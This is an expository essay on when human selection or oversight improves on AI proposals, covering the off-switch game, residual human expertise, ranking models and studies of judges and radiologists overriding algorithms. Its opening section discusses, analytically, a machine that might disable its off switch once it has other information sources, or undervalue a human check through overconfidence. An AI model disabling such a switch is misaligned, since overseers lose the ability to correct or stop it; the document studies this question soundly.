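The slope is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. A correction is any decision that overrides what the machine would have done by itself. The first term is the gain from the human stopping bad actions more often than good ones. The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they were unrelated to U.

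Suppose that 27% of the time, a human wrongly stops an action worth 1 point, and that she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's belief about the action's value has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the formula gives 0.178 − 0.303, so asking her loses 0.125 points on average. If the standard deviation is 2, it gives 0.562 − 0.352, a gain of 0.210. The human and the action's expected value are the same in both cases, but asking her helps in the second because the machine is less certain of the action's value. As an extreme case where the machine should not defer to the human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch.

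A machine that is certain of U therefore gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses by deferring to anyone else. This is right if the certainty is justified, but the machine computes the value of asking from its own belief, which may be wrong. An overconfident machine may therefore undervalue a check when it needs one most. Suppose an assistant expects a letter to be worth 1 point and believes that its errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, when in fact it is 2. It calculates that asking a perfect judge would gain almost nothing, but the real gain is 0.40.

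A designer could make the machine artificially unsure so that it defers more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show by simulation that a machine with inflated uncertainty proposes worse actions. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which is very large for a system that drafts letters. The researchers recommend that designers represent the machine's uncertainty accurately, which requires a way of measuring it.

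Other researchers have questioned the game's assumptions. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object that it treats the human as an irrational player and works out the machine's best action only for normally distributed beliefs and one pattern of mistakes, assumptions they consider unrealistic. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the machine a signal about her preferences and the machine then chooses an action. In the original game, the human's decision is also the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. This is close to the skeptic's argument for a better predictor, and the answer depends on whether the other sources contain what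 the human knows.

### Measuring what a person can add

*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the largest disagreements between an assistant's scores and people's can be a misleading guide to where the assistant needs human help. Suppose a head teacher would rate five letters 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. One assistant rates them 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. It is always two points too high, so anyone who has noticed the pattern can subtract 2 and recover her ratings exactly, and asking her adds nothing. Another assistant rates all five letters 6. Its average error is only 1.2 points, but its ratings contain no information about which letter she would like best, so that information has to come from her.

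Their method measures the part of human judgment that an AI's scores can't predict. It takes a set of past cases with AI scores, human judgments and known outcomes. It first fits the human judgments to the AI scores and keeps only what is left over. It then estimates how strongly the leftover judgment predicts the outcome. For a single judgment, the value of asking is

(effect of the leftover judgment on the outcome)² × (variance of the leftover judgment)

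Both factors are necessary, since an unpredictable judgment adds nothing if it is unrelated to the outcome. The square root of this quantity corresponds to r × s in the gain formula, the size of the residual multiplied by how well the human perceives it. If someone rates every draft on many menus, and the analysis uses only the differences within each menu, the same calculation also accounts for √(1 − c). The outcome must be measured separately from the rating, for example by the chooser's considered view a week later or the number of confused parents who call the school. Otherwise the chooser's ability to recognize better drafts would appear perfect by definition.

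Tan and colleagues applied the method to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, to predict each paper's average reviewer score. When they asked the language model GPT-5-mini to score each paper from 1 to 10, its scores were off by 1.87 points on average. They were generally far too high, and the model recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers the conference had rejected. The researchers then had it score ten aspects of each paper, such as clarity and originality, and fitted a formula to predict the reviewers' scores from these. The average error fell to about 0.70. With human judgments of all ten aspects and no AI scores, the error was about 0.48.

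Closing most of the original 1.87-point gap therefore took no new human judgments, although the correction relied on existing ones. Closing the remaining 0.22 points did require people, but only for a few aspects. The error was 0.475 with the AI scores plus human judgments of whether the evidence supports the claims, how original the work is and how significant it is. Choosing aspects by predicted disagreement was barely better than choosing at random and much worse than using Tan and colleagues' own criterion. With two aspects, the errors were 0.564, 0.580 and 0.486 respectively.

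These errors allow a rough estimate of r × s. If they are normally distributed, the fall from 0.70 to 0.475 means that the human judgments added information with a standard deviation of about 0.64 points. Someone choosing among four unrelated papers with equal AI-based predictions would then gain about 0.66 points (0.64 × 1.03) by consulting those judgments.

That estimate is probably too high for a single chooser. It uses the average judgment of several reviewers, and Tan and colleagues had a language model extract the aspect judgments from written reviews. The reviewers who wrote them also gave the scores to be predicted. In a stricter test, Tan and colleagues took the judgments from one review and predicted the average score given by the paper's other reviewers. Adding one reviewer's judgments of all ten aspects to the AI scores reduced the error by only 0.016 to 0.043 points. The same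 conversion puts r × s between about 0.2 and 0.35, and the gain from choosing among four papers in the same range. A lone reader can add something to a calibrated AI score, but much less than a panel can. The stricter test measures how well one reader anticipates others, so it applies better to choosing a letter to parents than to choosing a letter to please oneself.

The method can also miss judgments that are rarely needed but very important when they are. Between 1.6% and 3.8% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the human scores for ethics hardly varied, and the method never selected it for human review. The gain formula has a similar limit. It averages over ordinary differences in quality, so the loss avoided by stopping a rare bad option needs a separate calculation. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which aspects a person must judge regardless of the estimates. When one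 of the human judgments was reserved for ethics, the predictions were about as accurate as they were with one fewer judgment.

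## The editor choosing among strong drafts

An editor may recognize the best of several strong drafts even though she could not have written it herself. Recognizing it differs from *specifying* it, which means writing instructions in advance that would lead someone else to produce it. It also differs from *predicting* which draft she will choose, as the assistant does when it forecasts which letter the head teacher will take.

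If the head teacher picks letter A after a page of instructions has failed to produce it, recognizing the letter she wants is easier for her than describing it. But the assistant might still predict her pick, because a reward model can learn someone's taste even if they have never put it into words. Her choice therefore adds oversight only if her picks are better on average than both the assistant's top-ranked draft and what the assistant would write from her best instructions.

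Prolific, which recruits people for research, has some evidence that people judge AI output as a whole. It collected five ratings from each participant, and a single factor explained 65% of the variation in them. Participants mostly recorded an overall preference for one model or another, and someone who judges this way may have little to put in a set of instructions.

Prolific's best predictors of these preferences are right about 66% of the time. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a similar figure for its best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, which agreed with human choices on 67% of pairs. The much larger Nemotron-4-340B agreed on 59%. Prolific thinks the match between its 65% and 66% is probably not a coincidence, because a predictor can at best recover the overall impression. But the 66% is a rate of correct predictions, which would be 50% for random guessing, while the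 65% is a share of variation explained, which would be zero. Prolific leaves open whether its predictors are missing real preferences or whether people are just inconsistent. It could find out by asking the same people twice.

### Picking poems by hand

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, isolated the effect of human selection. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and it wrote several continuations of each. Each of 384 readers then compared ten GPT-2 poems with the professional originals and chose the one they preferred in each pair. Some readers saw the continuations that the two researchers had agreed were best, while others saw continuations drawn at random from the same set.

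The professional poem won an average of 6.69 of the ten comparisons against randomly drawn poems and 6.23 against hand-picked ones. Hand-picking therefore raised GPT-2's share of wins from 33% to 38%. In the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, where a poem with a one-point lead wins 73% of comparisons, the gain is about 0.2 points.

Another 185 people tried to tell which poem in each pair was written by a human, with a small payment for being right. They got 6.55 out of ten right when the GPT-2 poems were random and 5.37 when they were hand-picked, which is not reliably better than guessing. Hand-picking therefore did more to make the poems hard to identify as machine-written than to make people like them. One possible reason is that GPT-2's output was very uneven, so the researchers mainly helped by discarding obvious failures.

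The head teacher chooses among drafts already filtered to please, whereas the researchers chose from raw output, because GPT-2 was not trained for approval. The researchers were choosing on behalf of strangers, while she partly chooses for herself. Human involvement also helped in a later study, *Comparison of the Beauty of Human-Made and AI-Generated Haiku Poetry* (Hitsuwari, Yun and colleagues, 2022). Its participants found AI haiku made with human intervention more beautiful than haiku by AI alone or by people.

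Random drafts have improved much since then. *GPT Poetry* describes an experiment by Porter and Machery in which ChatGPT-3.5 imitated ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and nobody selected the better poems before readers saw them. Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling which poems humans had written, and tended to prefer the AI's. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates each judged six randomly drawn poems. They thought humans had written 52% of the AI poems and 54% of the human ones.

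An editor working with a recent model therefore gains much less by throwing out obviously machine-made poems. She has to improve the result by choosing among competent poems, whose differences are probably smaller and more a matter of taste. The 0.2 points from GPT-2 are a poor guide to how much that choice improves the result.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, comes closer to the head teacher's menu because people rank statements that a model has already selected for their likely approval. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes tests of the system on groups of about five people in the UK. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then wrote 16 candidate statements meant to express common ground.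 A reward model predicted how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner.

The machine repeated this several times to produce a short list of predicted winners, which the group members ranked. The same voting rule, applied to those rankings, identified the group's actual favorite. Each member then wrote a critique of it, the machine drafted revised statements, and the group ranked these.

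The main article does not report how often the live rankings matched the predicted ones, which would most directly measure what the live choice added. Some of its other results favor the skeptic, because they show that predicted approval is clearly good at finding statements people will like. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated vote did the most to produce statements people endorsed. An earlier version of the system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), also did significantly better with ranking by predicted approval than without it.

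The critiques provide evidence that the editor contributes something. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original winner 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked a mix of statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, even after the researchers allowed for length.

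So people's reactions to a draft gave the system useful information that their opening opinions had not. The weight of minority opinions also rose, from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in the revised ones, though people in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. The most likely explanation is that people who disliked the first statement could now point to what was wrong with it.

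This supports reacting to drafts over specifying preferences in advance, but the opening opinions averaged only 65 words, and longer ones might have supplied some of the same information. People also improved the statements by criticizing them, so the experiment is better evidence about editing a draft or asking for another than about choosing among finished drafts.

The groups also compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators, who had training and a bonus for winning, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. Drafting a good statement is evidently hard for people who can easily say which of two they prefer. But the comparison measured success by the members' own preferences, so it did not test whether they could recognize the better statement.

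In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues doubt that any model will predict people's preferences perfectly. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predicted rankings on the spot. These corrections would also provide the missing figure, since each one records a difference between what the model predicted and what the person wanted.

### Why two rankings can beat one

Suppose an assistant ranks n letters and shows the head teacher its top k. If k is 1, the assistant decides alone, and if k equals n, she does. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, ask which k gives the best chance of ending up with the best letter. They mainly use the Mallows model, in which the assistant and the person each form an imperfect ranking, and rankings with more mistakes are less likely:

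P(ranking) is proportional to e^(−φ × number of pairs in the wrong order)

A higher φ means a more accurate ranking. Donahue and colleagues prove that a human and an assistant together find the best option more often than either would alone if the two are equally accurate, their errors are independent, and the assistant shows exactly two options.

With three letters and φ = 1 for both the assistant and the head teacher, either one working alone would find the best letter 66.5% of the time. The assistant's top two include the best letter 91.0% of the time. When the head teacher picks from those two, she gets the best letter 69.3% of the time.

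The proof matches each rescue, where the editor corrects the assistant's wrong choice, with a failure, where she overrides its correct one. In a rescue, the assistant has ranked the best letter second. Swapping that letter with the assistant's first choice in both rankings turns the rescue into its matching failure. The swap removes one wrongly ordered pair from the assistant's ranking, which makes that ranking more likely by a factor of e^φ. It adds at least one wrongly ordered pair to the editor's ranking, which makes hers less likely by at least the same factor. Each failure is therefore at most as likely as its matching rescue, and some are less likely.

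The result depends on how accurate the two are relative to each other. The table gives the chance of ending up with the best of three letters when the assistant shows two of them.

| Assistant's φ | Head teacher's φ | Assistant alone | Head teacher alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 66.5% | 74.2% | 74.3% |
| 1.3 | 1 | 74.2% | 66.5% | 71.4% |

A more accurate person can gain a little from a less accurate assistant, because it removes some options that she might have picked by mistake. But if the assistant is clearly better at judging the letters by her own standard, her pick makes the result worse. Donahue and colleagues show that with three options, the assistant's lead has to be very small for the pair to do better than the assistant alone. The skeptic's case is strongest when the assistant is clearly better, as it might be when a tired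 head teacher works with a well-trained assistant.

The person's errors also have to be independent of the assistant's. Donahue and colleagues model *anchoring*, in which the assistant's order influences the person's own ranking. A fully anchored person treats the assistant's order as correct and makes her usual mistakes around it. The pair then always does worse than the assistant alone, regardless of how many options the assistant shows or how accurate either of them is. In the three-letter example with φ = 1, the assistant alone has a 66.5% chance of getting the best letter. The pair's chance is 55.2% if she is fully anchored and 62.4% if she gives equal weight to the assistant's order and the true one.

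An editor who always took the top letter would match the assistant exactly. An anchored editor does worse because she adds her own mistakes without adding any independent information. In simulations with five options, partly anchored people still helped if the assistant's influence was weak or the list was short. An assistant could weaken this influence by hiding its scores and showing the letters in random order.

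### A proposer with different preferences

Donahue and colleagues assume that the algorithm and the person have the same underlying preferences. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and finds that an algorithm with different preferences can sometimes help more.

In one example, Alice is choosing among three routes. She prefers route 1, then route 2, then route 3, but 10% of the time she mistakenly ranks route 2 above route 1. By herself, she takes the best route 90% of the time. A map app that shared her preferences and showed its top two would offer routes 1 and 2, and she would still be right only 90% of the time because she confuses those two. An app that ranked route 3 second would offer routes 1 and 3, and she would always take route 1.

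This app already ranks route 1 first, so if it never made mistakes, it could have sent Alice that way without asking. But suppose an assistant does make mistakes (φ = 1), and its underlying preferences also have the second- and third-best letters swapped. It still ranks the best letter first only 66.5% of the time. A head teacher, also with φ = 1, who picks from its top two gets the best letter 74.0% of the time, compared with 69.3% when their underlying preferences agree. The rate is higher because the assistant more often pairs the best letter with one that she can easily tell is worse.

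This works only if they agree about the best letter. If the assistant's preferences instead swap the best and second-best letters, she gets the best one 56.2% of the time, and would do better choosing from all three by herself. Song and colleagues prove more generally that the person benefits when the assistant swaps two options she values equally little, but does worse when it swaps her favorite with a worse option. Between these extremes, disagreement tends to help if one option is far better than those in dispute, the person is reasonably accurate and the disputed options are far apart in her ranking. It tends to hurt if she makes many mistakes or if both disputed options are nearly as good as the best.

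Only choosing the best letter counts as a success in these percentages. In practice the second-best letter may be nearly as good, and then confusing the two matters little. A mismatched proposer therefore helps most when one option is much better than the rest, as with a correct diagnosis, and less when the head teacher is choosing among several good letters.

### When approval training makes drafts alike

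An editor adds little by choosing among four nearly identical drafts of a letter. In the gain formula, the factor √(1 − c) shrinks toward zero as the drafts become more alike, and there is a theoretical reason to expect approval training to make them more alike.

Arumugam, Dong and Van Roy (2023), in *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence*, consider the usual way of comparing two AI systems. Both answer the same prompt, a randomly chosen person says which answer is better, and the system that wins more often is rated better. They prove that for any system that varies its answers, some system that always gives the same answer to a given prompt does at least as well on average.

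When a randomly chosen person compares two answers drawn from the varied system for the same prompt, each is equally likely to win, by symmetry. At least one of the system's possible answers must therefore win at least half of its comparisons with answers drawn from the system. A system that always gives that answer will do at least as well as the varied one.

In their illustration, two-thirds of people prefer one answer and one-third prefer another. Suppose the answers are a plain letter and a warm one. A varied system writes plain letters two-thirds of the time and warm ones the rest of the time, while a uniform system writes only plain letters. When readers compare one letter from each system, the uniform system wins 56% of the time, with ties between identical letters settled by a coin toss. But if each system writes four letters and the reader picks one, the varied system gives 93% of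 readers the kind they prefer, and the uniform system only 67%. Developers who test one draft at a time would therefore choose the uniform system, even though the varied one serves readers better when they can choose among several drafts.

Arumugam and colleagues give the example of an amateur writer who asks an AI system for a few dozen articles and picks a favorite, which is pointless if they are all the same. She could describe her taste in more detail instead, but they point out that people use such systems to avoid that kind of effort. They propose a different score, based on the probability a system gave to the answer the person chose. A system scores very badly if it gives zero probability to an answer some people prefer.

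The theorem shows that winning comparisons doesn't require variety, but it doesn't show that training always removes it. The penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model should preserve some. Still, studies have found less variety in practice. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), which tests readers' reactions to Czech poetry, cites research in which AI poems in English were less diverse than human ones in several respects, including meaning. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, cite several studies in which different users' creative work became more alike when they used language models.

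We can't tell from comparing AI poems with human ones whether approval training caused the sameness. Drafts can also be similar across users even when the options one user sees are varied. The head teacher might see four quite different letters and still send one that closely resembles other schools' letters. Her choice would improve her own letter but do little for variety across schools.

Developers can reduce sameness within a menu. To keep a range of positions among the candidates, Bakker and colleagues trained their statement writer on drafts that people had rated highly for quality, whether or not people agreed with them. They used predicted agreement only afterwards, to rank the candidates. The later Habermas Machine excluded exact duplicates but had no other way to ensure variety. Tessler and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that using the machine to maximize endorsement in very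 large groups might produce short, bland statements.

Song and colleagues offer a reason to include an unusual draft now and then. People who strongly prefer it will usually pick it, and everyone else will usually ignore it, so it can help a few people a lot with little harm to the rest. This depends on people recognizing that a draft is wrong for them, which they are less likely to do when its flaw is hidden.

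### Letting another model pick

If the proposer's drafts are varied, a second model could choose among them, much as PickScore could replace a stranger who picks images for a user. As Donahue and colleagues note, both parties in their theorem could be algorithms, and a second algorithm with independent errors and equal accuracy would improve the result as much as a person would.

A second model's errors probably would not be independent of the first's if its developers trained it on similar data. Matz and colleagues also found that models choose differently from people in systematic ways. For each of 1,000 users, they had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages the user already followed. A generic version received no information about the user, while a personalized version received the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. Both versions favored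 popular pages compared with random picks from the same pairs. Personalization reduced this tendency, but the personalized picks covered a narrower range of topics. The differences were small, between 0.08 and 0.31 standard deviations.

In a second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts from lists of 150. The generic version's picks were 2.2 standard deviations more mainstream than people's own, while the personalized version's were 0.74 standard deviations less mainstream. The personalized version's picks again came from a narrower range than the generic version's.

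A model that is right as often as possible can still narrow what people get. Suppose the head teacher wants a plain letter seven times out of ten and a warm one the other three, and the model can't tell which occasion is which. Its best policy is to predict the plain letter every time, so it will be right 70% of the time and she will never send a warm letter. To be right more often, it would need more information about each occasion.

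How much a second model can replace the editor also depends on whose judgment defines the best letter. If the aim is a letter that parents will find clear, a model trained on the reactions of many parents might choose better than the head teacher. If the aim is a letter she is willing to sign, the model's choice is right only when it matches what she would want after reading the drafts carefully. A second model could still narrow 64 letters to a varied four, so that she has time to read them carefully.

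## Knowledge of the situation that the proposer lacks

A second model could learn the head teacher's taste perfectly and still send a bereaved family a letter that compares the closure to a death, if it didn't know about last week's funeral. Facts like this are her private knowledge, and the assistant may lack them for any of four reasons.

- *Untyped facts* would fit in a sentence of her request, but she didn't include them. The funeral is one.
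- *Costly facts* would take too long to state. After twelve years at the school, she knows which families depend on the bus, which ones have quarrelled with the council and which ones read only the first line of a letter.
- *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge she can't put into words. She may sense that a sentence will sound cold to these parents without being able to explain why.
- *Undisclosed facts* are things she could state but won't, such as something a social worker told her in confidence.

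When she chooses live, she can draw on all four, because she can act on a fact without stating it. She can also mistake a hunch for knowledge, so relying on what she believes she knows can make her choice better or worse.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared expert judgment with statistical formulas, gave the classic example of a fact that makes a usually reliable prediction wrong. In the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, the example is a formula that predicts a man will go to the movies but doesn't take into account that he has just broken his leg. A psychologist who knows about the leg can be confident that he will stay home. But Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have information as clear as a broken leg, so they should rarely set aside a valid formula.

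Suppose the formula is right in 90% of ordinary weeks, and the man has a broken leg in 2 weeks out of 100. The formula alone is right in about 88 weeks. Someone who overrules it only for the broken legs is right in about 90. Someone who also overrules it in 8 ordinary weeks, because the man seemed tired or it looked like rain, is right in about 84. Overruling the formula for a broken leg gains one correct prediction, and overruling it in an ordinary week loses 0.8 on average, so the two broken legs make up for two mistaken overrulings but not three.

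People who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a count of 136 studies in a wide range of fields, at most 5% of which found experts' informal predictions more accurate than a statistical method. But that count compares experts with formulas, and an expert who predicts less accurately than a formula may still know something that would improve it.

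### A test for information the algorithm doesn't have

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that depends on two inputs. The algorithm can observe only the first, and gives it exactly the right weight. The expert observes both, but judges each only as high or low, with some random error. The expert can be much less accurate than the algorithm and still have information that no algorithm could extract from the first input alone.

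Their test looks for such information directly. Take two patients whose recorded data are identical, so that any algorithm using those data has to treat them alike. A doctor hospitalizes one and sends the other home. If the doctor has no other useful information, swapping the two decisions should do no harm on average. The test finds many pairs of this kind, swaps the decisions at random and checks how often the shuffled decisions are as accurate as the real ones. If they almost never are, the doctors were using something outside the data. In symbols, the test tries to reject

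Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that among cases with the same inputs X, the expert's judgment Ŷ is unrelated to the outcome Y.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts about the patient, including pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin. Doctors hospitalized 86% of them, although only about 42% later needed an urgent procedure, died within 30 days or returned to hospital after an early discharge. A simple rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors, and would have admitted 98% of the serious cases, compared with 99%.

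The doctors nevertheless had information that the score lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. The extra information therefore seldom made a difference between such patients. Doctors can learn by asking, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include them, and the patient's electronic record may not list them.

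This result applies only to algorithms that use those nine inputs. One that also used a transcript of the doctor's conversation with the patient might need the doctor less. The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. A patient in hospital can get an urgent procedure, which counts as a bad outcome in the study, more easily than a patient at home, so some of the 42 pairs may reflect the admission itself. Alur and colleagues think this problem is much reduced, because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure and because they counted discharged patients who came back.

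With more detailed data, few patients are exactly alike, so *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) treats cases as the same if no predictor in a given class can usefully separate them. Human judgment can help in the groups of such cases where it still predicts the outcome. On an X-ray task, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) found in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* that these groups made up nearly 30% of patients and could be identified in advance.

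The test also applies to an AI assistant, with X as the assistant's predicted score. If the head teacher knows something the assistant doesn't about what parents will understand, then among letters with equal predicted scores, the ones she prefers should lead to fewer confused phone calls.

### Knowledge that doesn't change the decision

Knowledge that passes the test is useful only if it also changes what somebody does, as Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) point out in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. Suppose an AI estimates a 30% chance of a disease, and a radiologist notices something that raises it to 45%. The new estimate changes the decision only if the doctors' threshold for treatment lies between 30% and 45%. If they treat only patients above 50%, they still won't treat this one, and if they treat everyone above 17%, they would have treated this one anyway.

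They define the value of a person's information as the average loss from keeping the AI's original choice after learning what the person knows. This extends the value of deferring in the off-switch game to any number of options. They estimated it for five radiologists, each judging five conditions on 500 chest X-rays, which gives 25 combinations of reader and condition. On average, the readers' judgments substantially improved the AI's predictions. When both kinds of error were equally bad, the X-rays on which a reader's judgment improved the prediction most also tended to be those on which it was most valuable for the decision. But when treating a healthy patient was five times as bad as missing a sick one, the reader's judgment had no estimated value for decisions in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the cases where reader and AI disagreed most, the reader's judgment left the best decision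 unchanged 97.4% of the time.

Unlike her assistant, the head teacher knows about the funeral, and that knowledge rules out letter B. But the assistant ranks letter C highest and would have sent it without her. C defends the closure and doesn't mention death, so the funeral gives her no reason to reject it. Her knowledge changes which letter is sent only if she rejects C for some other reason and would otherwise have picked B.

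### When people override an algorithm

Field studies show what people do with private knowledge when they are free to use it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large American city who could overrule an algorithm's advice to release or detain a defendant. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studies managers who could hire against the results of a job test. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied what radiologists knew, which isolates the value of the extra information, though it did not study overrides.

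| Study | Size | Design | Average result | Where people added something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | 62 judges, 37,855 cases | Compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate | Misconduct before trial rose by 2.4 percentage points | 10% of judges beat the algorithm |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 445 managers, 91,000 hires, 15 firms | Compares managers who made many exceptions with those who made few | Managers with more exceptions hired people who left sooner | No sign of higher output per hour |
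| Kesavan and Kushwaha | One retailer | Field experiment | Overrides cut profitability by 5.77% | Overrides raised profitability for products in their growth stage |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 227 radiologists | Randomizes access to patient history and AI predictions | AI predictions brought no significant gain | Patient history cut error by 4.0% |

The bail study is the most informative about individuals. Judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention. Lenient judges see more misconduct than strict ones simply because they release more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. The researchers couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned judges almost at random, so they could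 estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had overruled it at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm overruled it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data, so they weren't simply more cautious about overruling it.

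Angelova and colleagues also built a model that predicts each judge's decisions from the information the original algorithm used. This is close to what an approval-trained assistant does for the head teacher. The better judges clearly outperformed the model's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that they were using relevant facts the model lacked. The other judges would have made more correct decisions by following the predictions, because these left out whatever else influenced them that day.

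The evidence on what each group of judges was adding is weaker. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The others also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, with no detectable benefit.

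Most of this knowledge was readily available. The judges generally decided before speaking to anyone, using a report that listed the risk score alongside facts the algorithm didn't use, such as homelessness or evidence of mental illness. A better algorithm could have used those facts too. The better judges' advantage therefore came mostly from facts that hadn't been entered into the algorithm, and from their skill at picking out the ones that mattered.

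In the hiring study, the test graded applicants green, yellow or red. A manager made an exception by, for example, hiring a yellow applicant when a green one had applied and was not hired. People in these jobs stayed for a median of only 99 days, so turnover was a major cost. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicant pools were similar. They might have been choosing people who would work better but leave sooner, but where firms recorded output per hour, the exceptions did not improve it.

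This evidence is less direct than the bail study's. Hoffman and colleagues couldn't observe job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. Their comparison also shows that managers made too many exceptions, but some of those exceptions could still have been right.

The merchants' overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. This is probably because an algorithm has little useful data on a product with a short or fast-changing history, so a merchant's knowledge of the market can add more. If so, the head teacher has more to add to a letter about a closure, which her assistant has never handled, than to her fortieth letter about a school trip.

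Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists chest X-rays, sometimes with the patient's history and sometimes with the predictions of an AI that had only the X-ray. They measured error against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The history made the radiologists more accurate, so it contained information the image didn't. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they moved their estimates toward its predictions, but on average they became no more accurate. They improved when its predictions were confident and got worse when they were uncertain. Statistically combining the radiologists' estimates with the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than using either alone, so the radiologists had useful information of their own, even though they combined it badly with the AI's.

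Overrides helped when the person knew a relevant fact the algorithm didn't use and could distinguish it from irrelevant ones. Most people in these studies couldn't make that distinction. This counts against the head teacher, because the algorithms that outperformed those people were much simpler than a current AI assistant and left more room for private knowledge to help.

The judges, managers and merchants were all pursuing a result that somebody else had defined, such as less misconduct or more profit. Her position is different when the aim is a letter she is willing to sign, because she decides what meets that aim.

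### Why not just tell the AI?

One objection is that the head teacher could type "there was a funeral last week" and let the assistant choose. This is often the best solution for facts that nobody has typed in. Typing one sentence takes less time than reading four letters, and it improves every later draft too.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tests how well people can tell an AI their preferences in words. In the experiment, 267 people made 13 choices, each between two lotteries, and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. They had a financial reason to write good instructions and could look back at their choices as they wrote. They then made 13 new choices themselves. An AI given the earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of the new ones, while an AI given the written instructions predicted 71%. Two of the earlier choices were enough for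 an AI to predict as accurately as it did with the instructions.

The difficulty was mostly that people had trouble putting the relevant information into words. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, another AI could use them to predict people's choices about as well as it could from the past choices, so the information can be expressed in words. People also had little idea which method worked better for them. About half communicated better through choices and a quarter through instructions, yet when they had to pick one of the two AIs to act for them, they did not pick the more accurate one significantly more often than chance.

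This partly supports the skeptic, because approval training learns from past choices, and doing so worked slightly better than asking. But the experiment concerned stable tastes about risk, and every lottery's odds and prizes were shown. Past choices can't convey a new fact such as the funeral, so the assistant has to be told about it, find it out itself or rely on the head teacher's choice.

Telling also takes effort. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model a user who decides how much to tell an AI about what she wants. She minimizes

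cost of communicating + loss from output that doesn't match her preferences

and the AI fills in whatever she leaves out with what is typical of other users. People with common preferences tell it nothing and accept the default, because a small mismatch isn't worth the effort of correcting. People with less common preferences explain themselves. Those with the most unusual preferences do the work themselves, because explaining would take too much effort. Castro and colleagues find that the users whose own voice suffers most are neither the most typical nor the most unusual. They are the people in between, who use the AI and put up with part of the mismatch.

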